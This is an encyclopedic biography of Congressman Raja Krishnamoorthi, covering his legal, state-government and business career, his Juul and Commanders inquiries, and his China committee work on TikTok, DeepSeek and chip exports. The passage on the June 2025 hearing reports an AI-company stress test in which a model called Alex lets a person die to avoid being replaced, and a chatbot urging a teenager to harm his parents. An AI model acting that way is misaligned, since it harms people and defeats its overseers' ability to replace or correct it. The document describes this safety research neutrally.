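# Raja Krishnamoorthi: his career from engineering and law to the House China committee

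## Education, law practice, state posts and business before Congress

Raja Krishnamoorthi (born July 19, 1973) is an American Democratic politician who has represented Illinois's 8th congressional district, in the west and northwest suburbs of Chicago, since January 2017. He trained as a mechanical engineer and then as a lawyer, held three posts in Illinois state government and ran a small technology company before he entered the House of Representatives. From February 2023 to January 2026 he was the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition from China. As of December 2026, he is serving the last weeks of his fifth term. Instead of seeking a sixth, he ran for the US Senate and lost the Democratic primary of March 17 to Juliana Stratton, the state's lieutenant governor (Pyke 2026, *‘We have to move forward’*).

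A primary is the election in which a party's voters choose its candidate for the general election. Committees, chaired by members of the majority party, do most of the detailed work in Congress. The ranking member is the senior minority-party member of a committee or subcommittee, and leads that party's side but does not set the agenda. The House sets up select committees by resolution to deal with particular subjects. In January 2023 it created one on competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party (the China committee). The China committee investigates and makes recommendations, while other committees handle the bills. Krishnamoorthi kept his seat on it after he stopped being its ranking member. He is still ranking member of the House Oversight Committee's subcommittee on health care and financial services.

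### Engineering, law and the Obama campaigns

Krishnamoorthi was born in New Delhi and came to the United States as a baby. He spent part of his childhood in public housing before his father found a teaching post in Peoria, Illinois, and he later described his government work as repayment for the housing help. He finished high school in Peoria as a valedictorian. At Princeton, according to his congressional office, he earned a degree in mechanical engineering with highest honors and a certificate, similar to a minor, from the school of public policy. He then graduated with honors from Harvard Law School.

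While still a law student, Krishnamoorthi wrote an empirical study of Chicago's experiment with local school councils. The city had moved operating decisions about its public schools from a central Board of Education to these councils, which parents dominated. In *Making Local School Councils Work* (Krishnamoorthi, 1999), he asked which features of a council's governance, if any, mattered for elementary pupils' achievement, and what the Illinois legislature could do about them. He concluded that training members might affect how well a council functioned, and might through that raise achievement. Lawmakers had already made some training compulsory and encouraged more, and he thought they might have to go further. He was right to be cautious, since a school whose council takes training seriously may already be better run, and he acknowledged that the link between training and achievement remained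 under-researched. The *Journal of Law & Education* published the article in July 2000.

In 1998 someone at a civil rights reception in Chicago introduced Krishnamoorthi to Barack Obama, then a state senator, because they had gone to the same law school. Krishnamoorthi told the story in Roll Call's *Winning wasn’t everything for Krishnamoorthi. Then along came Obama* (2021). Obama ran unsuccessfully for Congress against the incumbent, Bobby Rush, in the 2000 Democratic primary. Krishnamoorthi researched policy questions for the campaign and wrote short memos in his spare time. In a 2016 interview with The Hindu, he called himself a "low level researcher".

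If Krishnamoorthi's own recollection is right, this campaign came before his clerkship with a federal judge, not after it as some biographies have it. He told Roll Call that he was a law student at the time, with a summer position at a law firm, and in Roll Call's *Take Five* (2017) he dated the telephone call that recruited him to 1999. Such a clerkship follows the law degree. Law clerks research the law for a judge and help draft opinions. He clerked for Joan Gottschall, a former staff attorney for the Federal Defender Program in Chicago. She had been a magistrate judge on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois from 1984 and became a district judge there in 1996, according to the court's *Judge Joan B. Gottschall*.

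After the clerkship, he practiced law in Chicago at Kirkland & Ellis, a large firm, where he handled contract, securities and white-collar criminal matters. According to his 2016 campaign biography on Raja for Congress, he became a partner at an unnamed Illinois firm.

In the summer of 2002, Obama asked Krishnamoorthi to run policy for his Senate campaign, which few people then took seriously. Krishnamoorthi accepted the unpaid role, which amounted to a second full-time job on top of his law practice. His work went beyond policy. He had earlier done advance work for the presidential campaign of Bill Bradley, the former senator and basketball player, and he used that connection to arrange a meeting between Bradley and Obama in the basement café of a Chicago hotel. Bradley eventually endorsed Obama.

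Sources differ on his title in Obama's 2004 campaign. The earliest, *Forrest Claypool Endorses Raja for Comptroller* (2009), published by Krishnamoorthi's own campaign for state comptroller, describes him as "serving first as issues director and then as a senior adviser". By 2016 some sources also used "policy director", including Karerat in The American Bazaar that year and The Hindu after talking to him, although The Hindu went back to "issues director" when it reported Obama's endorsement of his House campaign. Krishnamoorthi recalled in 2021 that he and Obama had settled on "issues director" or something like it. That is the better title to use, though the difference is slight because both describe the same unpaid work. After the 2004 victory, Obama invited him to Washington. He stayed in Illinois, partly for family reasons and partly because the campaign had made him think about public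 service in the state.

### Three posts in state government

Krishnamoorthi's first state post came soon after, on the board of the Illinois Housing Development Authority, which finances housing for people on low and moderate incomes. He chaired its audit committee. An audit committee oversees an organization's accounts and auditors but does not decide who gets a loan, so his later claim to have helped thousands of families find affordable housing is best read as a claim about the agency, which he helped supervise.

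In 2006, while he was practicing law, Illinois attorney general Lisa Madigan appointed Krishnamoorthi a special assistant attorney general in the new Public Integrity Unit, which she had created to pursue corruption. He has fairly consistently said that he helped to "start" or "establish" the unit, but Karerat's article called him a "founding prosecutor", which suggests that he tried cases in court. Neither his official biography nor his campaign's names a case that he brought, though setting up an anti-corruption office is useful work in Illinois and leaves less of a public record than a conviction does.

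Krishnamoorthi's third and largest post was deputy treasurer for policy and programs, to which Alexi Giannoulias appointed him after becoming state treasurer on January 8, 2007. The treasurer holds and invests Illinois's money, while the comptroller keeps the central accounts and orders payments into and out of the treasurer's funds. Accounts of Krishnamoorthi's dates do not all agree, but he cannot have started under Giannoulias before January 2007, and his own campaign was calling him a former deputy treasurer by November 2009. The later biography on Raja for Congress gives his length of service as two years, which fits 2007 to 2009 and puts him in the office for all or nearly all of 2008.

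Harvard Law School's *Former HLS grad takes state government position* gives the fullest list of his duties. He was to oversee:

- pension investment policy;
- Bright Start, the state's college savings program;
- the unclaimed property division;
- the venture capital fund;
- linked deposit programs, in which the state places money with banks that agree to lend cheaply to farmers and businesses;
- a home ownership program.

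His biographies focus on two of these, unclaimed property and the venture fund. Unclaimed property is money that a company holds for an owner it can no longer reach, such as a forgotten bank account or an uncashed check. The company must hand it to the state, which keeps it until the owner or an heir comes forward. Krishnamoorthi's 2016 campaign credited him with using technology to return more of it to taxpayers at lower cost.

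Outside figures for the start of his time there neither confirm nor refute the claim. The Illinois Auditor General's *Report Digest Office of the State Treasurer Nonfiscal Officer Responsibilities* shows that the number of claims paid rose 23%, from 40,125 in fiscal 2006 to 49,185 in fiscal 2007, while the money paid out rose 10%, from $84.0 million to $92.2 million. But the state's fiscal year runs from July to June, so Giannoulias's predecessor, Judy Baar Topinka, was treasurer for the first half of fiscal 2007. The sum paid out had also grown faster in fiscal 2006, by 23%, when she was treasurer for the whole year. A fair test would need the figures for fiscal 2008 and 2009 and the division's costs.

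The venture fund invested state money in young technology companies. In the 2016 biography, Krishnamoorthi helped run the fund, "assisting in the creation of hundreds of good-paying jobs". In later versions he oversaw it, and the jobs claim no longer appears. Such job counts are hard to check even with access to the financial records, because some of the companies would have found other investors and hired the same people.

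Bright Start drew much harder scrutiny. Families put money into the program to pay for college, and those whose children were close to college age tended to choose its safer funds. One of these was Core Plus, a bond fund managed by OppenheimerFunds. Coen and Lighty (2010), in *Inside Bright Start fund's flameout*, reconstructed its collapse for the Chicago Tribune from e-mails and documents that the paper had obtained under the state's open records law. In late 2007 Oppenheimer moved more of the fund into mortgage-backed securities, seeking a higher return. By May 2008 the treasurer's staff were worried about the results, and in August the director of college savings programs, Shirley Yang, wrote to the managers that her office was struggling to explain why it should stay with the fund. A staff briefing two days later warned that leaving would lock in heavy losses. Giannoulias stayed with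 the fund, and his office did not order new contributions into Treasury bonds instead until November. When the change took effect on December 4, Core Plus had lost 38% of its value for the year, while similar funds had gained about 5%. The program lost $150 million.

Illinois recovered about half of that. Claims Journal's *Illinois Reaches $77M Settlement with Oppenheimer Over College Fund* (2009) reported that Oppenheimer would pay $77.23 million, to be distributed to the account holders. The firm admitted no wrongdoing. Analysts told the Tribune that no other state with money in such Oppenheimer funds had reacted faster than Illinois.

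Bright Start was in Krishnamoorthi's portfolio, and he was Yang's superior, at least on paper. Coen and Lighty's account does not mention him, however; it quotes only Yang's e-mails and describes only Giannoulias's decisions. What Krishnamoorthi advised during 2008 remains unclear. David Miller, a rival in the 2010 primary for comptroller, raised the question of Krishnamoorthi's responsibility, according to WBEZ's *The Election File Voting Guide* (2010), but the Tribune and the Sun-Times still endorsed Krishnamoorthi. He seems to have shared responsibility for supervising a program that went badly wrong, but there is no evidence that he made the decision to hold on. His official and campaign biographies mention the unclaimed property division but not Bright Start.

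### Infrared detectors and solar cells

After leaving the treasurer's office, Krishnamoorthi became president of two related firms in the Chicago area, Sivananthan Laboratories, which worked on national security technology, and Episolar, which worked on renewable energy. The Hindu's 2016 profile said he had founded a renewable energy business, but his own campaign that year said only that he was president of the two companies. Sivalingam Sivananthan, a physicist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, founded Sivananthan Laboratories. A company statement said it was formed in September 2009 as a spin-off from an older firm, EPIR Technologies, and named a Dr. Grein as president, so Krishnamoorthi was not the first to hold the job. The laboratory was modeled on Bell Laboratories, the telephone company's research arm, and was meant to do basic research and help small companies turn the results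 into products.

Its science was based on mercury cadmium telluride, a semiconductor that converts light, including infrared, into electricity. An electron in a semiconductor can carry current only after absorbing a minimum amount of energy, called the band gap. The energy of a particle of light, in electronvolts, is about 1.24 divided by its wavelength in micrometers. The human body's heat radiation is strongest at roughly 10 micrometers, where each particle carries about 0.12 electronvolts, far less than silicon's band gap of 1.1. The band gap of mercury cadmium telluride depends on the proportions of mercury and cadmium, so a manufacturer can set it low enough for this radiation to free electrons. An array of these detectors then produces an electrical image of warm objects in the dark. UIC Today's *Congressman looks closer at UIC technology* describes the material as central to the night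 vision technology that the US military uses. Solar cells also convert light into electricity, which is why a night vision laboratory became interested in solar power.

Krishnamoorthi's biographies do not identify who paid for the research. The university laboratory behind it had built ties with government and industry since 1982, and the military use of the detectors made the government an obvious customer. Sivananthan was responsible for the physics, and Krishnamoorthi worked on the commercial side. He told Roll Call in 2017 that he had run a company that made and sold infrared night vision and solar technology, and had wanted it to grow.

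This work did not give him experience in making AI chips, though his later work in Congress on their export could suggest otherwise. An infrared detector senses light and puts out a signal, while an AI processor is a silicon circuit with billions of transistors that does arithmetic. The laboratory's later move into AI was in software. Krishnamoorthi (2019), a former member of the team, noted in a Congressional Record tribute, *Recognizing the Tenth Anniversary of the Founding of Sivananthan Laboratories*, that it had "in recent years" taken up machine learning tools to process infrared images automatically.

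While working in business, Krishnamoorthi also held two unpaid or part-time roles. He was vice-chair of the Illinois Innovation Council, which promoted new technologies as a source of growth and jobs in the state. He also co-founded InSPIRE, a nonprofit that trains students and veterans in solar technology. The physicist Sivananthan also helped found it, according to the White House's *Champions of Change* profile of him.

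Krishnamoorthi was still president of both companies when he won the Democratic nomination for the House in March 2016. He resigned before taking his seat to avoid conflicts of interest. One company sold to the defense market and the other to the energy market, and members of Congress vote on the defense budget and energy policy.

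## Winning a House seat and leading investigations

Krishnamoorthi lost two Democratic primaries before he won an election. In the February 2010 primary for comptroller, David Miller, the rival who had brought up the Bright Start losses, beat him by 393,405 votes to 384,796. The margin was 8,609 votes, or about one percentage point, and a third candidate, Clint Krislov, received more than seven times that many votes. In March 2012 Krishnamoorthi ran for the House nomination in the 8th district and lost by a much wider margin, taking 33.8% against Tammy Duckworth, an Army veteran who had lost both legs in Iraq. She won the seat that November.

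In 2016, Duckworth ran for the Senate, which left her House seat open. Krishnamoorthi won the March primary with 57% of the vote, ahead of Michael Noland, a state senator, with 29% and Deb Bullwinkel with 14%. About 79,000 people voted, three times as many as in 2012, partly because Democrats were choosing between Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders on the same day. Krishnamoorthi's total rose fivefold, from 8,736 to 44,950.

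In November he beat the Republican, Pete DiCianni, with about 58% of the vote. He had Obama's endorsement, according to Ducharme's 2019 Time profile, *The D.C. Lawmaker Going Toe to Toe With Big Vape*. He may not have needed it by then, since his 17-point margin was almost the same as Clinton's in the district. He won re-election with 66% in 2018, 73% in 2020, when only a Libertarian opposed him, and 57% in both 2022 and 2024.

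### Committee posts and the 2018 education law

Krishnamoorthi entered the House in the minority in 2017 and spent his first term on the Oversight Committee and on Education and the Workforce. When Democrats took control of the House in January 2019, he became chairman of Oversight's subcommittee on economic and consumer policy, a post he held until Republicans took over in January 2023. In 2019 he also joined the Intelligence Committee, which oversees the spy agencies and held hearings that autumn on the first impeachment of Donald Trump. City Club Chicago's *Fighting the Teen Vaping Epidemic* (2019), the notice for a talk he gave that October, does not list Education and the Workforce among his posts. He was still on Oversight and Intelligence in December 2022, and his office's *Press Kit* from that month also lists a seat on the select subcommittee on the coronavirus crisis.

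His main early bill was the Strengthening Career and Technical Education for the 21st Century Act, which he worked on with Glenn "GT" Thompson, a Pennsylvania Republican. It overhauled the Carl D. Perkins Act, which helps pay for vocational courses in high schools and community colleges, and gave states more flexibility in using the money. The House passed it unanimously in June 2017. The Senate had not acted by November, so the two men organized a letter from 235 other House members urging the Senate education committee to take up the bill. The Senate eventually passed it, and Trump signed it in July 2018. This was a good result for a first-term Democrat in a Republican House, though Thompson's sponsorship was essential because a member of the minority cannot bring a bill to the floor alone. The unanimous vote also suggests that the bill had few opponents to begin with.

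### What a subcommittee chair can do

The chair of an investigating subcommittee calls hearings, invites most of the witnesses, asks companies and agencies for documents and publishes what the staff find in them. The chair can also choose almost any subject to investigate. When Krishnamoorthi wrote to the e-cigarette company Juul in June 2019, he cited House Rule X, which lets the Oversight Committee investigate "any matter" at "any time".

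A House subcommittee has much less power to act on its findings than to investigate. A chair's letter is only a request. Forcing a company to comply takes a subpoena, which the chair of the full committee issued on the Oversight Committee. Neither the committee nor its subcommittees can fine a company, take a product off the market or prosecute anyone. Krishnamoorthi's subcommittee could not even handle a bill on e-cigarettes, since those go to the Energy and Commerce Committee. He could, however, present evidence to the public and to agencies that had the legal power to act on it.

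### The Juul inquiry

Juul sold a small device that vaporizes a nicotine liquid, and Krishnamoorthi put its share of the US e-cigarette market at 75%. The share of high school students who had used an e-cigarette in the past month rose from 11.7% in 2017 to 20.8% in 2018. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates tobacco products, was already investigating. It had demanded documents from Juul in April 2018 and inspected the company's headquarters unannounced that September. The surgeon general and other senior health officials had called teenage vaping an epidemic. Nearly a dozen Democratic senators wrote to Juul about its marketing in April 2019, according to Fortune (2019).

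*Chairman Krishnamoorthi of the Subcommittee on Economic and Consumer Policy Opens Investigation* (2019), published by his office, reproduces his June 7 document request to Juul. He gave the company two weeks to produce records going back to January 2013. He asked for, among other things, a list of every celebrity and influencer it had engaged, with dates and sums; its deleted social media posts; its reasons for selling pods with 5% nicotine in the United States; and everything it had already given to the FDA and to the attorneys general of Massachusetts and North Carolina. Juul welcomed the chance to describe what it called its "industry leading actions" against underage use.

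The subcommittee held hearings on July 24 and 25. On the first day, two New York students described a Juul representative's visit to their school. They said that, with no parents or teachers in the room, he had called the product "totally safe" and told one of them to mention Juul to a friend who was addicted to nicotine, as a safer alternative to smoking. Robert Jackler, a Stanford professor who studies tobacco advertising, testified that Juul's early promotions, with their youthful models and launch parties, copied methods that cigarette makers had pioneered.

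On the second day Krishnamoorthi released what the company's own records contained. In the House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Supplemental Memo for Hearing* (2019), staff drew on about 55,000 non-public documents and concluded that Juul had "deliberately targeted children". They gave these examples:

- Juul paid at least $10,000 for access to students in class, in summer school and at Saturday sessions for those caught vaping. The supporting agreement is with one high school district, Agua Fria.
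- It paid $89,000 to a police activities league in Richmond, California, for a program for 12- to 17-year-olds who faced suspension for using e-cigarettes.
- It paid $134,000 for a five-week summer camp for 80 children from grades 3 to 12, run through a charter school. This is the basis for the statement that Juul targeted children as young as eight.
- It hired a marketing agency in March 2015 to find 280 influencers in Los Angeles and New York and supply them with the product.

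The payments are well documented, but the motive is harder to establish because the money was nominally for prevention and health education programs, and staff wrote the memo for the subcommittee's Democratic members only. The memo's weakest claim is that Juul recruited "thousands" of influencers to market to teenagers. One figure, 28,751, counts people already on Juul's mailing list whom a later analysis classed as influencers. Another, 12,500, comes from a marketing update about how many influencers a promotional tour would reach. Neither figure shows that Juul engaged that many people, or that their followers were teenagers.

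The evidence on schools is stronger. Juul employees said their programs were "eerily similar" to those of the big cigarette makers. Ashley Gould, the chief administrative officer, testified that the company had funded only six schools or youth programs, and had stopped in 2018 after learning that tobacco companies once paid for similar ones. The dates in the memo make that explanation less convincing, because Gould had sent colleagues a paper about Philip Morris's abandoned youth campaign on May 18, 2018, but the Agua Fria agreement and the invoice for the summer camp both date from late June. According to Medical Xpress (2019), Juul said it ended the school programs that September.

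James Monsees, Juul's co-founder, gave the company's main answer, that it had developed the device for adult smokers and had never intended teenagers to use it. According to CBS News' *Juul Exec*, an Associated Press report, he pointed out that Juul had closed its Facebook and Instagram pages and pulled several flavors from stores. Jackler had told the subcommittee that Monsees once credited his research with shaping Juul's marketing. Monsees replied that Jackler had misunderstood him and that the company had studied old tobacco advertising to learn what to avoid.

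James Comer, a Kentucky Republican, objected that the committee was once again using its authority to question a private company about its business, according to EdNC's account of the second day, *Juul ‘specifically and on purpose not a cessation product’*. He also warned that hasty regulation could keep smokers from one of the most successful products for quitting. This was a serious argument, since many adults do use e-cigarettes in place of cigarettes. But Juul could not openly agree with him, because a product sold as a treatment for smoking faces a much higher regulatory bar than a tobacco product. Monsees therefore insisted that Juul was not a cessation product, even though he had just testified that it could help adults stop smoking. Gould conceded that Juul had run no clinical trials on whether it did.

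Krishnamoorthi raised this contradiction in a 53-page letter asking the FDA's acting commissioner, Ned Sharpless, to act against what Krishnamoorthi considered unapproved medical claims. In The Hill's *House Dem accuses Juul of illegally advertising*, a Juul spokesman responded that "switching" smokers to another source of nicotine was different from getting them to quit. An FDA spokesman said Juul's marketing was already part of the FDA's wider investigation and the agency would have more to share early the following week.

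### What came of it

The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2019), sent to Juul on September 9, accused the company of claiming without authorization that its products were less risky than other tobacco products. Federal law requires a company to obtain an FDA order, supported by scientific evidence, before making such claims, and Juul had none. This is a separate offense from selling to minors, but the agency was especially concerned that a Juul employee had made the claims to children in school. The letter was not legally binding, but it gave Juul 15 working days to describe its corrective steps and mentioned fines and seizure as possible next measures.

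All four school remarks that the FDA quoted came from the July testimony. In a second letter that day, the agency asked about matters that FDA officials said the hearing had revealed, including Juul's approaches to Native American tribes, health insurers and employers. But the FDA also relied on its own inspection and on a letter from Juul's chief executive, Kevin Burns, which the company had e-mailed to a parent and posted on its website in spring 2018. The agency might well have acted against Juul's health claims without the hearings, but it would have had less evidence about what the company told children.

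Krishnamoorthi's part in Juul's next moves is much less clear, because the hearings were one of several pressures on the company and there is no good way to say how much they added. On September 25 Juul replaced Burns and suspended all its broadcast, print and digital advertising in the United States. Annett (2019), in *Juul CEO Is Stepping Down As Vaping Takes a Beating*, reported that it also promised not to lobby the Trump administration over its proposed curbs on vaping. By then a lung illness had sickened more than 500 people and killed seven, although investigators later linked it mainly to bootleg cannabis products. Trump had announced a plan to take most flavors off the market, and Massachusetts had banned all sales of vaping products for four months the day before Juul's announcement, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Juul to end e-cigarette advertising and lobbying as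 CEO leaves*. CBS, WarnerMedia and Viacom had dropped e-cigarette commercials the week before, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Juul replaces CEO, halts advertising in US*. Juul had spent more than $31 million on television spots since January, so it was giving up valuable advertising, but it had already lost some of it.

That September, Krishnamoorthi formed a caucus against youth vaping with Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois and Peter King, a New York Republican. In October he introduced a bill to limit the nicotine in vaping products, but it did not become law. When the administration backed away from its flavor ban, he called another hearing in December and told the FDA to issue the ban immediately. He had already described the agency to Ducharme as "kind of AWOL".

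In June 2022 the FDA ordered Juul's products off the market. Krishnamoorthi called the decision an "earthquake" in Daily Herald's *Krishnamoorthi speaks to significance of FDA's Juul ban*, but admitted that he had not necessarily expected it. His inquiry had concerned marketing, whereas the FDA said it lacked enough data to judge the products' toxicological risks, TIME reported. Juul went to court the next day, and the ban did not last. The FDA authorized some Juul products in July 2025 and the newer JUUL2 in August 2026, concluding that the benefit to adults who switch completely from cigarettes outweighed the risks, including menthol's appeal to young people. Krishnamoorthi condemned the JUUL2 decision in his office's *Krishnamoorthi Blasts FDA Decision to Authorize New JUUL2 Vaping Products* (2026). He had always left aside the question of adult smokers, telling Ducharme in 2019 that he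 did not know whether adults should vape, only that children should not.

### The Washington Commanders

In 2021 Krishnamoorthi opened an inquiry into the Washington Commanders football team and its owner, Dan Snyder. It began with reports of widespread sexual harassment at the team and his complaint that the National Football League had been too secretive about its own investigation of them. By April 2022 the inquiry had expanded to the team's finances. The subcommittee reported evidence that the Commanders had routinely kept security deposits they owed to customers, turned some of the money into revenue and concealed ticket income from the league. The team denied any financial misconduct.

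The next month Krishnamoorthi canceled a fundraiser after learning that lobbyists had promoted it with messages that referred to the inquiry. One of the lobbyists, Mike Manatos, said that neither Krishnamoorthi nor his staff had known about the messages. Canceling was still sensible, because the target of an investigation can easily complain if the chairman appears to be raising money from it. Snyder testified to the Oversight Committee in a private deposition that July and sold the team in 2023.

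## Leading the Democrats on the House China committee

The new Republican-controlled House created the China committee on January 10, 2023, by 365 votes to 65, according to The Washington Times (2026). On February 1, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, made Krishnamoorthi its ranking member. The post gave him a much larger subject than e-cigarettes or football, but less say over what to investigate than he had as a subcommittee chairman.

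The founding resolution of the House Select Committee on the CCP, on the website of the US Congress, allows the committee to hold public hearings on China's economic, technological and security progress, but its members have to take their bills to other committees. Rule VI of its *Rules of the Select Committee* provides for subpoenas, but the majority controls their use. In practice, the committee's influence depends on its chair and ranking member signing the same letters and bills, which shows other members that a proposal has support in both parties. Krishnamoorthi co-signed letters and bills with two Republican chairs, Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin and, after Gallagher left Congress in April 2024, John Moolenaar of Michigan.

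All 65 votes against creating the committee came from Democrats, some of whom feared that its rhetoric would feed hatred of Asian Americans. The Congressional Asian Pacific American Caucus asked for strong representation on it because anti-Chinese sentiment in Congress could lead to more hate crimes, AsAmNews reported. Some lawmakers urged Jeffries to pick an Asian American as the senior Democrat, Han reported in *11 Democrats named to US-China competition panel*. Krishnamoorthi, a member of the caucus, also warned against "dangerous rhetoric" when he was appointed. He generally criticized the Communist Party, not Chinese people. In December 2025, for example, he urged the Department of Homeland Security to release Guan Heng, a Chinese national who had documented the mass detention of Uyghurs and faced deportation, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Press Releases*.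 It would be hard to show whether the committee increased or reduced hate crimes.

### The TikTok law

The most important law to come out of his partnership with Gallagher concerned TikTok, the Chinese company ByteDance's video app, which had about 170 million American users. Krishnamoorthi argued that the Chinese government could make ByteDance hand over Americans' data and could use the app's recommendation algorithm to influence what they saw.

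In December 2022, before the committee existed, Krishnamoorthi and Gallagher introduced a House bill to block transactions by social media companies under the influence of China, Russia and several other countries. Senator Marco Rubio of Florida introduced it in the Senate, and its sponsors presented it as a ban on TikTok. It did not pass. The bill the two congressmen introduced on March 5, 2024 instead prohibited app stores and hosting companies from distributing or maintaining TikTok unless ByteDance sold it to an owner outside China's control.

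Krishnamoorthi therefore insisted that he wanted a sale, not a ban. That was a fair description of the bill, but ByteDance could not decide on a sale alone. China had put recommendation algorithms under its export rules in 2020, so its government could block a full sale, and the app would then have to close.

His best evidence was ByteDance's admission, in December 2022, that employees had obtained American journalists' user data while looking for the source of leaks. He gained another argument on March 7, 2024, when TikTok sent users a notice urging them to call Congress. Many did, including some children, and Krishnamoorthi took this as showing how the company could mobilize its audience. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill that day by 50 votes to 0, and the House passed it on March 13 by 352 to 65. Neither the employees' use of the data nor the calls to Congress proved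 that the Chinese government had used TikTok against Americans, and the public case for the law was mainly that it could.

The American Civil Liberties Union and other opponents objected that closing the app would stop its users from reaching their audiences. This objection was strong, especially against the argument about influence, because protecting adults from foreign propaganda is not normally the US government's business. The Senate did not take up the House bill on its own, but Congress included a version with a longer deadline in a foreign aid package, which President Biden signed on April 24, 2024. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* on January 17, 2025. It relied on the risk to users' data and did not decide whether fear of manipulation would have been enough to justify the law.

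TikTok shut down in the United States for several hours that weekend, around the January 19 deadline. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law and repeatedly extended the order, although the law allowed only one 90-day extension, with conditions. In January 2026 a joint venture took over the US app. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the law's 20% limit. The app survived, so Krishnamoorthi got roughly what he had asked for, a year after the deadline. The weakest part of the deal is the algorithm, because the venture licenses it from ByteDance and the law bars the two from cooperating on operating it.

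### DeepSeek and the June 2025 hearing

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that rivaled leading American ones. On January 30 Krishnamoorthi and Moolenaar asked the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, to review the case for export controls on the chips DeepSeek relied on. Export controls require government permission to sell certain goods abroad. The two men also wanted tighter controls on shipments through third countries, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025).

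The committee's report on DeepSeek followed in April. It recommended rewarding people who report export violations and more closely monitoring China's progress toward highly advanced AI, according to Mondaq's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek*. On April 16 the two men also wrote to the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, about DeepSeek's possible use of its products.

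Krishnamoorthi drew on this inquiry at a hearing on June 25. The House Select Committee on the CCP's transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), shows that he opened with the example of a woman who had lost her speech to a stroke and regained it with the help of AI and a brain-computer interface. He contrasted this with a therapy chatbot that had encouraged a teenager to get rid of his parents, and with a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun. He said DeepSeek was sending Americans' data to the Chinese Communist Party. He announced that he and Moolenaar were introducing the No Adversarial AI Act that day, to stop the federal government from using Chinese and Russian AI models.

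He then defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that "meets or exceeds human capabilities and can take action without human intervention", and illustrated it with a film clip of people fighting a rogue machine army. He said that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, but that no AI, American or Chinese, "should be released until we know it is safe". He was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to humans. He finished by opposing the deportation of AI researchers and cuts to federal science grants.

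It is difficult to race China while holding models back until they are safe. Another witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, addressed this problem more directly. He distinguished the commercial and military contest with China from the race toward superintelligence, in which any country might lose control of what it built, and he suggested a narrow dialogue with Beijing about that danger. Congress can keep Chinese models out of federal agencies but cannot stop Chinese companies from releasing them, and Krishnamoorthi's statement contained no proposal comparable to Beall's.

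While questioning Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, Krishnamoorthi showed that Anthropic's model Claude had refused to write a blog post promoting eating disorders, while DeepSeek had complied. He also raised an Anthropic experiment in which an AI called Alex let a human called Kyle die to save itself from replacement. Clark replied that the company put its models into extreme situations to study them, then answered yes when Krishnamoorthi pressed him. Krishnamoorthi had described the result correctly, though the scenario was artificial.

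*Washington is waking up to AGI*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, quoted his call for safety as one of several signs that lawmakers were taking the subject seriously. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, was more critical in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. He disliked the opening statement's jumble of chatbots, robot dogs and science fiction, and complained that the clip Krishnamoorthi attributed to *The Matrix* was not from that film. But he agreed that AI should be safe before release and called the point about deporting researchers excellent. His main objection to the AGI Safety Act was that nobody yet knows how to align AGI with human values or make it obey human laws. A legal requirement might still be useful, since it could keep an unsafe system off the market, but a regulator would need a way to tell whether a developer had met it.

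Mowshowitz also found a gap in the argument about DeepSeek. Krishnamoorthi's evidence was the company's privacy policy, which says it stores data in China. That policy covers DeepSeek's own app and online service, but anyone can also download the model and run it on their own computers without sending data to DeepSeek. Concern about data storage alone would therefore not require a ban on every copy, though there are other reasons to keep the model out of government. Clark, for example, testified that DeepSeek tests its systems for conformity with party doctrine.

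The No Adversarial AI Act would require federal officials to publish a list of AI from foreign adversaries. Agencies could not buy or use that AI without approval from Congress and the White House budget office, according to MeriTalk. The bill went to the House Oversight Committee, on which Krishnamoorthi sits, and was still there in September 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 4142 (119th) Legislative Design*. Congress partly addressed the same issue in the annual defense act of December 2025, which restricts the acquisition of certain foreign AI technologies, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

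Krishnamoorthi appears never to have introduced the AGI Safety Act, as no bill text or number can be found.

### Nvidia's chips

Krishnamoorthi's position on AI chips was simpler and changed little. He believed the United States should not sell its best ones to China. On January 2, 2025, he and Moolenaar urged the Biden administration to go ahead with its AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and for the weights (the learned numerical values) of some AI models. They wrote that Chinese companies were getting around existing controls by using foreign subsidiaries and renting computing power outside China. They wanted to deny advanced chips to any country with a Chinese military base, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Express Support and Call For Redlines* (2025). They conceded that reasonable people could disagree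 about the rule's complexity.

Nvidia argued that the AI diffusion export rule would weaken American competitiveness, and Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, warned of "draconian restrictions", according to Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025). Ken Glueck of the software company Oracle predicted that the rule would shrink the global chip market for US firms by 80% and give that business to China, according to the Lexington Institute's *Commerce AI Diffusion Export Rule*.

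At the June hearing, Krishnamoorthi answered the claim that export controls would stunt Nvidia's growth with a chart showing that its revenue had surged after earlier controls. Clark confirmed that American AI companies kept needing more chips than they had expected. This was a good reply to that claim, but it does not address the longer-term worry that Chinese customers will turn to domestic suppliers and help them catch up. Clark also had a stake in the issue, since his company buys such chips and competes with Chinese developers.

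Krishnamoorthi had told Semafor that he hoped for legislation to keep policy from bouncing back and forth between administrations. His concern proved justified when Trump moved to rescind the diffusion rule in May 2025, the month it was due to take effect, according to TechTarget's *Trump targets AI diffusion rule as big tech talks AI race*.

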